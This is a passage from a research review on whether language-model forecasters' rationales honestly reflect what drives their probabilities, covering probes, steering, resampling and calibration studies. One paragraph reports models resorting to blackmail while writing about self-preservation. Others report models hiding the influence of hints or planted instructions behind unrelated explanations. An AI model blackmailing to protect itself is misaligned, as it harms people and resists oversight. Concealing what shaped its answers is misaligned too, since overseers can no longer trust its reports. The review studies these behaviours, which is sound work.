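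On 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' training data ended, the leaked share without a search tool was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. These shares are five to nine times those on questions too recent for the models to remember, so the method does detect memories, but only those that the model writes down. When the models reviewed their own rationales for leaks, Qwen's leaked share fell to 1.6%, while its Brier score worsened only from 0.195 to 0.201. The other two models' scores hardly changed. The leaked claims may never have helped much, or the models may have removed them from the text and kept using what they remembered, as the results of Li and colleagues would suggest.

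Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, ran something close to a hidden-cue experiment on forecasters. They gave three open-weight models the latest figures for US interest rates, inflation and growth and asked for forecasts a year ahead. One version of the prompt had the real date, such as November 15, 2008, while the other had the same figures but the date February 15, 2030. Both included an instruction to ignore everything that had happened after a cutoff three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction should have made roughly the same forecasts in both versions.

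The researchers collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates, and the two sets differed significantly for every model and every economic variable. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020. A change of date can legitimately affect a forecast, but changing the fake date from one future date to another usually had a much smaller effect. The main exceptions were some of Qwen3's forecasts, for which the two effects were similar in size.

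Eliseev and Seleznev also read samples of the explanations. With the 2008 date, the models mostly interpreted growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7% as the start of a recession. With the same figures dated 2030, they emphasized inflation more. Kimi-K2 often cited events that it was supposed to ignore, such as stress in the financial system. The date's influence was harder to detect in DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations. The model sometimes argued that recession was the greater risk because interest rates were already very low. That argument is reasonable and uses only the figures in the prompt. It is suspicious only when compared with the 2030 version, where the same low rates led to the opposite emphasis. Arcuschin and colleagues saw the same kind of switch with the river and the salt flat.

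The outcome of an open question can't be in a model's training data, so none of this directly makes live forecasts less trustworthy. But rationales from tests on past events are poor evidence of how well a model reasons. A rationale that seems to predict the 2008 recession from three statistics will impress a reader, but the model may have been trained on text about the recession.

### The wording of the question

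If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening, it should give a 30% chance when someone asks whether the event will fail to happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures departures from this rule by the profit a trader could make from them whatever the outcome. If the forecaster gives a to the event and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit under a logarithmic scoring rule is

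−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is 0.011 for forecasts of 70% and 40%, and 0.223 for forecasts of 90% and 50%. In the first case, the trader's own price would be about 65%, between the 70% from one wording and the 60% implied by the other.

This check uses only the probabilities, so a forecaster could pass it with two rationales that contradict each other, or fail it with two that each look fine. The effect of rewording can also be hard to correct for. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) had a model rewrite each question in a standard form and then answer that version. This brought no clear improvement, partly because the model didn't rewrite different wordings of a question in the same way.

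The experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues is the best evidence on whether a model's reasoning discloses an effect of wording, but its questions were about settled facts. It suggests, but does not show, that a forecaster would behave similarly when asked whether one party will win more seats than another and then asked the reverse. The effect might be larger in forecasting, which involves more judgment and usually has respectable arguments on both sides. It might also be smaller, because many forecasting prompts have the model write out a scenario for each outcome before it gives a number.

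Framing could affect a forecast even when the question stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tests advice in high-stakes decisions by keeping the scenario fixed and changing only whether a sentence describes the chances as a gain or a loss. Researchers could test a forecaster in a similar way, describing a base rate as six successes in ten past cases in one prompt and as four failures in ten in another, then comparing the probabilities and rationales. They would need both prompts to see the effect, because a rationale that cites four failures in ten can report the evidence accurately without showing whether the forecast would have been higher if the prompt had counted the successes.

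## Whether the forecast is settled before the reasoning is written

Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger version of the model in the removal and insertion tests, gives much the same answers and probabilities when researchers prevent it from reasoning first. Much of its forecast therefore seems to come directly from the prompt. Other forecasters depend more on their reasoning, and editing a model's trace often changes its answer. Even if a forecast is settled early, the trace can still include the evidence that settled it.

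### Answering without reasoning

Forced answering makes a model answer without writing any reasoning first. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used this method on the 32B model. The researchers gave the model its usual prompt and started its reply with an empty reasoning section and the opening of the answer field, so it had to continue with its answer and probability. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning.

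| | Test questions | Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Al Jazeera, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles in the prompt | Usually | Usually | No |
| Immediate answer matches the most common reasoned answer | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| Rank correlation between average confidence with and without reasoning | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the test questions and by less on the other two sets. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. About 200 of the 302 immediate answers on the test questions were wrong, so reasoning corrected only about eight.

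The match was only 67%, but reasoned answers also differ from one another. In the 8B model, a question's most common answer appeared in at most 66% of reasoned runs. If the 32B model varies as much, its immediate answer predicts the usual reasoned answer about as well as another reasoned run would. Many of the mismatches could then be due to sampling noise rather than reasoning that changed the first answer.

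Sarfati and colleagues also conclude that the model's confidence is independent of its reasoning. This is too strong, because even a high correlation between the two conditions allows sizable differences on individual questions. If average confidence has a standard deviation of σ across questions in both conditions, and the correlation between the conditions is r, the gap between them has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.90 and an illustrative σ of 0.25, that is 0.11, more than twice the shift that counted as high-impact in the removal test. Some of this gap would be noise, but some could come from the reasoning. As in the removal test, the two probabilities can also refer to different answers.

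The researchers then measured how undecided the model was before it reasoned. They took its eight most likely immediate answers, scaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if one answer has all the probability, 0.69 if two share it equally and 2.08 if all eight do. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the third of questions with the lowest entropy, from 35% to 39% in the middle third and from 9% to 13% in the highest. These gains average about 3 points, somewhat more than the overall 1.9, but both figures are small. On two-thirds of the questions, reasoning moved probability towards the answer that already had the most.

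A simple classifier could use these signals to decide when to skip the reasoning. It cut the generated text by 30 to 47% and kept accuracy within about a point of the usual level. On questions where the reasoning was skipped, the model largely didn't need a trace to reach the answer.

### Forecasters that need their reasoning

*FutureSim* (2026), a test in which AI agents forecast replayed world events, compared GPT 5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort. With no reasoning, the model's probabilities scored extremely badly, although the accuracy of its answers suffered less. Models in the test spent a large part of their reasoning deciding what probability to give. Reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more for GPT 5.5's probabilities than for its answers. By contrast, Eternis-Forecaster's average confidence hardly changed without reasoning.

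*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions. When the model reasoned and searched freely, its forecasts were much worse at low reasoning effort than at higher effort. They worsened less in a system that broke each forecast into set steps.

Both of these forecasters ran their own searches, so less reasoning may also have meant worse evidence. Eternis-Forecaster received a fixed prompt, so its test better isolates what reasoning adds to evidence the model already has. It was also trained specifically to forecast, and may have learned to give a sensible probability without working it out in text.

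The benefit of reasoning varies between models even on the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reasoning before answering improved Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and GPT-5 improved with a larger reasoning budget. Instructing Llama 3.1 to reason before answering lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. The result for one 32B model is therefore weak evidence about commercial systems, especially those that search while forecasting.

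### What a probe reads

A probe reads a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Sarfati and colleagues trained one on layer 20 of the 8B forecaster to predict whether the forecaster's answer would turn out to be correct. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations across the text, combines the averaged numbers into a single score z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Given one correct and one incorrect forecast, it scores the correct one higher about 75% of the time.

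They applied the probe to all 1,792 changed prompts from the removal and insertion tests. The sizes of the probe's shift and the stated probability's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the shifts were in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. The directions also mostly matched in the 107 removals where the probability moved but the text showed no change.

The probe, which the paper calls a lie detector, predicts whether an answer is correct but does not identify the evidence behind a forecast. If researchers remove the only article that names the stadium, the answer is less likely to be right and the model will probably state a lower probability. The probe's output and the stated probability would then both fall, even if the activations that the probe uses did not help produce the stated probability.

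The comparison with the text is also uneven, because the correlation of 0.565 covers both removals and insertions, while the text's correlation of 0.215 covers only removals. Inserting an article written to mislead will often cause large shifts in both the probe's output and the probability, and mixing such cases with milder removals can raise the correlation.

In the silent removals, the probe moved by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.088 in other cases with nearly the same shift in probability. Sarfati and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the two kinds of case differently. But the probe should also move less if more of the silent shifts were sampling noise. It would also move less if it was reading activations from the reasoning, since the reasoning changed less in the silent cases.

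The probe adds little here as a practical audit. Measuring the shift in its output requires running the forecaster with and without the article, and the stated probabilities from those two runs already show whether the forecast moved. A probe would be more useful if it could flag an undisclosed influence from a single run, which this experiment didn't test.

Probes that read only the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted correctness about as well as the forecaster's stated probability did. The prompt is the same for every run of a question, so these probes can only learn which questions the model tends to get right. They could do well by detecting easy questions, even if the model hasn't yet chosen an answer. That is a simpler explanation than the forecast being settled early, though the result fits both.

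Steering tests whether an internal signal drives a decision by changing the signal and checking whether the decision changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used it on decisions about whether to call a software tool. A probe could predict these decisions before the model had written any reasoning, and pushing the activations towards the other choice reversed between 7% and 79% of them, depending on the model and the test. Pushing in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

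*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found similar early signals in five small models that had not been trained to reason at length. The signals were weakest on logic problems, where writing out the reasoning usually helped most. Steering changed few answers in a reasoning model. Both studies show that a model can write reasons for a decision it has already made, but neither steered a forecaster's probability, so they don't show how often forecasters do this.

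### Recall questions and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's answer becomes predictable during its reasoning. (Boppana and Sarfati also worked on the Eternis paper.) The team stopped the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe to predict the model's final choice, which is closer to detecting a decision than probing for correctness is. They also forced the model to answer at that point, and had another language model read the trace so far and say whether it pointed to an answer.

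On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering usually predicted the model's choice from the start, well before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe assigned its leading answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence never changed.

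On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the text reader improved over the trace, with a difference of 0 meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so early commitment was less common on the harder questions but still substantial. Some gap at the start is unavoidable, because a reader can't find an answer in text the model hasn't written yet.

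Even on MMLU, some reasoning changed the outcome. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, then switched when the difference between versions came up in the trace. Traces in which the probe's confidence was high throughout had about half as many reconsiderations and similar turns per step as the others. A trace that changes direction is therefore more likely to reflect real uncertainty, although the change in the text doesn't reliably coincide with the internal shift.

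Forecasting resembles recall when an article in the prompt contains the answer, because the model only has to find it. It resembles the science questions when the forecast needs several steps, such as working out a monthly risk from a record that has stood for 14 years. But many forecasts are hard because the evidence to settle them isn't available. Eternis-Forecaster was wrong most of the time and still gained little from reasoning, and the correct answer appeared in only 5% of the prompts with the highest entropy. On such questions, a model may settle on a guess early and write a long trace without getting closer to the truth, so difficulty alone is a poor guide to whether a forecaster's reasoning matters.

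### Changing the trace

A model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it because of what it writes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted a misleading argument instead, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though reasoning did little for accuracy on that task. If a model gives the same answer when forced to respond without its reasoning, it didn't need that reasoning, but different reasoning might still have changed the answer.

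*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out a further limit of forcing an answer partway through a trace. An early sentence may set up a plan that leads to the decisive calculation much later. If researchers force an answer before that calculation, the plan appears to have had no effect.

Their alternative is resampling. They cut the trace just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. They then compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence:

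importance = Σ pₐ ln(pₐ / qₐ)

Here pₐ is the share of runs giving answer a without the sentence, and qₐ is the share with it. If a forecaster answered Yes in 80% of runs with a sentence and 50% without it, that sentence's importance would be 0.22. On ten difficult maths problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations, which often followed from an earlier plan. Calculations had ranked highest under forced answering.

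Resampling can also test whether a reason the model states affects its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail and write about protecting themselves. They resampled until no self-preservation statements remained anywhere in the trace. This barely changed the decisions (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003), even though anyone reading the trace would naturally have taken self-preservation as the motive. A forecaster could similarly write a sentence about the status quo that its prompt encourages but that has no effect on its probability.

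Edits by researchers can miss an influence that resampling finds. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences they had written themselves or taken from other traces, and the effects were mostly close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated in that context had much larger effects. So if researchers change a figure in a forecaster's trace and its probability doesn't change, the reason may be that the edit doesn't fit the surrounding argument.

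They also found that a trace can influence the answer without disclosing what influenced the trace. They gave a model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had affected the answer by influencing many small choices in the reasoning. A market price could influence a forecast in the same way, by affecting which articles the model discusses and when it stops looking for objections.

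Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted instructions in the reasoning of three models to leave an expected item out of a list, such as Albert Einstein from the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Across 50 such lists, the expected item normally appeared more than 99% of the time. It appeared in 8 to 26% of lists when the planted text gave an absurd reason for leaving it out, hatred of humans, and in 7 to 44% when the reason sounded reasonable.

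When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the absurd reason only 1 to 18% of the time and the reasonable one 14 to 71% of the time. Otherwise they gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields. These rates may be somewhat too low because, by their description, the researchers asked about every list with planted text, even those that had kept the item. If no answers about those lists counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate for reasonable hints would rise from 35% to about 63% among the lists that had changed. The planted text was also a direct order, which is easier to follow than a weak argument. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the summaries that commercial forecasters show their users.

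Text can have a more direct effect if the system is built to use it. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to a separate model that forecasts numerical series such as electricity demand. The language model reads the series and a description of an event, then writes its reasoning and a short instruction about what should happen. Its internal activations from all of this text feed into the numerical model, which makes the forecast.

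To test whether the forecast depends on the instruction, the researchers replaced the sentence about how high the series would go with five versions, whose stated levels ranged from a small fraction of the series' typical high to well above it. The stated level and the forecast peak had an average rank correlation of 0.74, and the peak was higher with the highest version than with the lowest in 97.0% of cases. This is good evidence that the text affects the forecast.

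The system's forecasts respond to an instruction about the peak, but this is weaker evidence that its own reasoning explains them. The researchers edited instructions that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written with access to the future values. When a judge compared the system's own text with its own forecasts, agreement averaged 3.26 out of 5, against 2.53 when the text came from a different example. The system's description of a forecast therefore often doesn't match the details.

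### Early decisions and true reasons

If a forecast is settled before the reasoning starts, part of a typical rationale may be false. Suppose the trace starts from a base rate of 20%, adds 15 percentage points for recent news and ends at 35%, but the model would have given 35% immediately. The calculation in the trace may then have had no effect on the forecast. A reader who finds that the base rate should be 10% would expect the forecast to fall, but it might not. In Cox and colleagues' steering experiments, one model even supported an answer that the researchers had forced on it by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

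But a rationale's claims about evidence can be true even if the model writes them after it has chosen its forecast. A forecaster might read an article that names Jan Breydel Stadium, settle on that answer at once and then cite the article. The citation is accurate, and the reader can check the article. In the stock test by Zhang and Stadie, the models gave their number first and still usually named the invented event that had changed it. A rationale written after the forecast can still have what Siegel and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness.

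The second argument is stronger for a reader who wants to know which evidence matters. Early commitment is a good reason to distrust an account of how the forecaster weighed the evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. Sarfati and colleagues can't tell whether traces omit influential articles more often when the forecast is settled early, because they ran the removal test on the 8B model and forced answering on the 32B model. Running both tests on the same model would allow a comparison between questions where its immediate answer is nearly certain and questions where it isn't.

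## Whether the stated probability follows from the written argument

Rationales usually list reasons without giving their weights, so even a complete list of what influenced a forecast may not explain its probability. Models also seem to differ more in how they turn evidence into a probability than in how well they find and read it. Some consistently give probabilities that are too high, and readers can't detect this error from a single rationale. When the argument contains numbers, though, the better models can often calculate the right answer from them.

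### One argument, several numbers

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 forecast whether a Nigerian lecturers' union would start a national strike of at least a week between October 15 and December 31, 2025. A two-week warning strike had begun on October 13, too early to count. The agent's rationale gave reasons to expect a new strike: the union's president had threatened one, many branches had voted to continue, and most recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones. As reasons against, it noted that negotiators had made progress on five of seven demands and that the Senate was mediating. The agent wrote that it was balancing these points and gave 72%.

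The same paragraph could have ended with 55% or 75%. Suppose "most" warning strikes means 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the progress in negotiations lowers the odds by a fifth, to 1.2 to 1. The probability is then 55%. If "most" means 80% and the negotiations lower the odds by a quarter, the result is 3 to 1, or 75%. The rationale contains none of these figures, so a reader can't tell which calculation is closer to the model's, or whether the model made one. No qualifying strike took place, so the Brier score would have been 0.30 for a forecast of 55% and a worse 0.56 for 75%.

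Words like "likely" only narrow the range of possible probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models converted such expressions to numbers much as people do, but gave the same expression a higher number when they already believed the statement it described. A prompt can fix the scale by defining each expression, as one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does, with "better than even" as 50 to 60%, "likely" as 60 to 70% and "very good chance" as 70 to 80%. Without a scale like this, the reasons given for the Nigerian forecast fit all three.

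Real forecasts can also give similar reasons but different probabilities. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models the same ten news sources and the same market prices for a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal. The market put Madrid's chance of winning at about 74%, GPT-4o at 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 79%. Both models cited Madrid's superior quality, its lineup problems, its new tactics and the absence of Al Hilal's top scorer. GPT-4o wrote that it had adjusted slightly for Madrid's problems, while Gemini wrote that other factors significantly outweighed those problems. These statements explain why one forecast is below the market and the other above it, but not why they are nine points apart instead of three or twenty.

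### Scores for each step

Yang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 score models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The forecasts came from their benchmark, Prophet Arena, which gives every model the same sources and market prices.

| Model | Using sources | Extracting evidence | Combining evidence | Turning reasoning into a probability | Recognising uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
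| GPT-5 (high effort) | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 |
| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 |

Apart from Llama 4 Scout, these models scored similarly on sources and evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same score for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 was 0.95 points ahead on combining it and 0.30 ahead on turning the reasoning into a probability. Across all 11 model versions, the gap between the best and worst was about 1.8 points on each of these two criteria, compared with 0.74 for sources and 0.86 for extracting evidence.

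More reasoning mainly improved GPT-5's later steps. Between minimal and high effort, its score for using sources stayed at 3.69, while its score for combining evidence rose from 3.26 to 4.14 and its score for the final step rose from 3.58 to 3.97. At medium effort it scored 3.66 on the final step, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its lead on that step depended on the extra reasoning.

People who scored 170 of the reasoning traces with the same criteria differed from the judge by about 0.4 points on average, and more than 94% of their scores were within one point of the judge's. That is reassuring, but agreement this close isn't hard to reach when most scores are near the middle of a five-point scale. More importantly, the judge can only assess whether a probability is reasonable given the argument. It would mark down a rationale that favours Madrid and ends at 20%, but it could give full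 marks to both the 70% and 79% forecasts.

The researchers used a prompt that asked for more explicit reasoning so that the judge would have enough text to assess. The prompt did not significantly change the models' Brier scores, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it mainly produced a structured summary. The judge may therefore have been scoring accounts of forecasts that the models would have made anyway.

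### The same research, different forecasts

Liptay and colleagues separated research from judgment more directly. Their benchmark, BTF-2, has 1,417 questions about events in late 2025 and a stored collection of about 15 million documents, so that agents can research past events without seeing later news. Four models forecast the questions twice, once after doing their own research and once from the same prepared summaries without searching further.

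| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same research | Calibration, same research | Refinement, same research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

The last two columns split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + a constant that depends on the questions

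Calibration here measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen, so lower is better. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better.

Opus was the most accurate when it did its own research but fell behind Gemini when both read the same prepared summaries, so much of its lead came from finding better evidence. The remaining differences come from how each model used the evidence. GPT-5.4 distinguished likely events from unlikely ones about as well as Gemini, but its Brier score was 0.015 worse, and 0.014 of that gap came from worse calibration. The summaries raised GPT-5.4's refinement from 0.057 to 0.068, but its calibration penalty also rose, from 0.010 to 0.026. Liptay and colleagues don't explain why its calibration got worse.

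Adding forecasting advice to the prompt changed the score as much as switching between Gemini and Opus. With the same research, Gemini scored 0.129 with the advice and 0.141 without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.006 to 0.018).

This experiment still doesn't isolate the step from argument to probability, because each model wrote its own argument from the shared research. To do that, researchers could remove the probability from a finished rationale, give the text to several models many times and ask each for a probability. If the original probability was 72% and the answers ranged from 50 to 80%, the written argument would not determine the original number.

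Expert forecasters also reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's weakest forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24. One kind of error was producing a great forecast and then falling back to a more conservative starting estimate. Something similar happened on a question about whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would pass a recycling and reuse bill by the end of 2025. In one run, the agent never found out that the coming UN climate summit in Brazil gave the government a reason to pass the bill, and it forecast 30%. In a second run, it found material on the summit but forecast only 35%. The Chamber passed the bill on October 29. On a set of hard questions, the agent's forecasts had a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs, so the 5-point difference doesn't show that the summit material affected the forecast.

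Liptay and colleagues built a more accurate forecaster, which gave the Brazilian bill 70%. How the forecast could turn out wrong was among the top three of ten themes in 38% of its rationales, compared with 10% of the Opus agent's. Such doubts should affect how far a forecast moves from 50%, but the rationales followed a set structure that may have encouraged these doubts. The methods they list for improving accuracy also include averaging several runs and correcting the result against past forecasts. Both change the probability without adding a reason to the rationale.

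### The stated probability and the internal signal

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares stated probabilities with a probe's estimate of whether the answer is correct. It measures calibration by sorting forecasts into bins according to their stated probability and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. When Eternis-Forecaster 8B stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, a gap of 23 points. When it stated about 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. Its probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated.

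The researchers repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The ranking columns give the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
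| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The Eternis model's stated probabilities rank its answers from doubtful to likely as well as the probe does, so their main fault is in the scale. This suggests that the problem is more in how the model reports its uncertainty than in a lack of information about which answers are doubtful. The GLM models' stated probabilities seem to lose some of that information, since the probes rank answers better. After the researchers removed outputs whose reasoning had already revealed an answer or a probability, the probe's advantage remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but not for GLM-4.7-Flash.

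The probes may also be better calibrated because the researchers trained them on outcomes. Each GLM probe learned from 11,835 forecasts already marked right or wrong, so it could learn how often the model tends to be right and adjust its probabilities to match. The stated probabilities had no such correction. A table that replaced 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would also remove much of the Eternis model's error, without looking inside the model.

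Sarfati and colleagues tried a correction like this only on maths problems. For a model trained to report its confidence, the corrected stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe was better at ranking. The Eternis probe's calibration error also rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on questions from a new source, Al Jazeera, where the stated probabilities had an error of 0.178, so part of the probe's good calibration probably came from the questions it was trained on. The experiment shows that the activations contain enough information to produce a better-calibrated number, but not that the model had already computed that number and then stated a different one.

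Changing the activations gives more direct evidence of a reporting problem. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small group of components that push a model to state high confidence whether or not its answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's information about its accuracy and its stated confidence lie in almost perpendicular directions in its activations. Steering the stated number to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The steering result is stronger evidence than the angle, which proves little on its own because unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular in a space this large.

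Alur and colleagues' forecasters gave probabilities too close to 50%, while the Eternis model was overconfident when its probabilities were above 50%. A reader who doesn't know a forecaster's record can't tell from a rationale whether to move the probability toward 50% or away from it.

### Moving by the right amount

Bayes' theorem gives the right size for an update. If a forecaster thinks an article would be three times as likely to appear if the event were going to happen, reading it should triple the odds. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, turned this into a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For evidence x and two possibilities c₁ and c₂, such as Yes and No:

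expected update = ln[P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = ln[P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many pieces of evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 40%, or odds of 0.67, and reads the article. The expected update in log odds is ln 3 = 1.10, which triples the odds to 2 and raises the probability to 67%. If the forecaster moves only to 55%, the observed update is 0.61, a little over half the expected size. A model whose updates were always that same fraction of the expected size would still have a coefficient of 1, because correlation ignores scale. The slope of observed against expected updates shows the shortfall.

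Imran and colleagues tested models of up to about 15 billion parameters, without chat training, on items such as how a stated taste for social observers changes the odds that someone's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. In the ten models whose full results they list, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was generally higher for larger models. The slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48, so the models updated less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. These probabilities came from the models' word predictions, so the study doesn't cover probabilities that models state.

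*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applies the coefficient to both internal and stated beliefs. In one game, the model's opponent was one of two types with known habits. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type. The researchers read the model's internal belief with a probe and separately asked the model for its stated belief.

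In the early rounds, the internal updates were much closer to Bayesian than the stated ones, so the models had better information than they reported. Both kinds of update then got worse. The internal coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 in this game, and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game with a hidden player.

Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the probe, rather than the model, was inferring the opponent's type. An equally simple predictor that saw only the raw moves and rules was near chance at identifying the type, so the model must have done some of the inference. The forecasting study lacks this useful control, although Sobotka and colleagues did train their probe on the true answers.

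The models also made poor use of their beliefs. Choosing the best action given the probe's reading of those beliefs would have improved the expected payoff in about 95% of the matrix games, and the models similarly underused their stated beliefs. A forecaster does something similar when its rationale mentions a conflict between two articles but its probability doesn't reflect that conflict. However, the games had precise rules, and the correct update to most news isn't known.

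### Probabilities that contradict one another

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' forecasts obey basic rules of probability, using 30 sets of related questions based on ForecastBench. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90% chance that it would close below $140, even though any close below $140 is also below $150. It also gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September and an 88% chance of there being none, which adds up to 123%.

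When each question had its own chat, the models broke each rule in more than half of the cases, with few exceptions. When the related questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to 1 case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The high violation rate in separate chats is partly due to a strict test that counts any deviation as a violation. The models gave a single number with some randomness, so two forecasts that should add up to 100% would often miss by a few points. Also, one pair of supposedly equivalent questions asks whether courts will "block" or "strike down" postal-ballot restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so different answers could both be right. But sampling noise of a few points can't account for the 123%.

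Yang and colleagues found much better consistency when models forecast all the outcomes of an event together. When one outcome implied another, as Bitcoin passing $220,000 implies passing $200,000, every model put the two probabilities in the right order at least 90% of the time. The prompt included market prices, which would have helped. Consistency within one response also doesn't show that the argument supports the first number, because a model that has just written 35% for a blockade can subtract to get 65% for no blockade.

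Filbry and colleagues also tested models on invented proteins, with prompts that gave every probability needed to work out the answer. After one measurement, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 97% and 3%. Without reasoning, Gemma answered 64% and 36%, which ranked the candidates correctly but gave the likelier one too little probability. With reasoning, it got the exact answer, which followed from a written calculation that a reader could check step by step.

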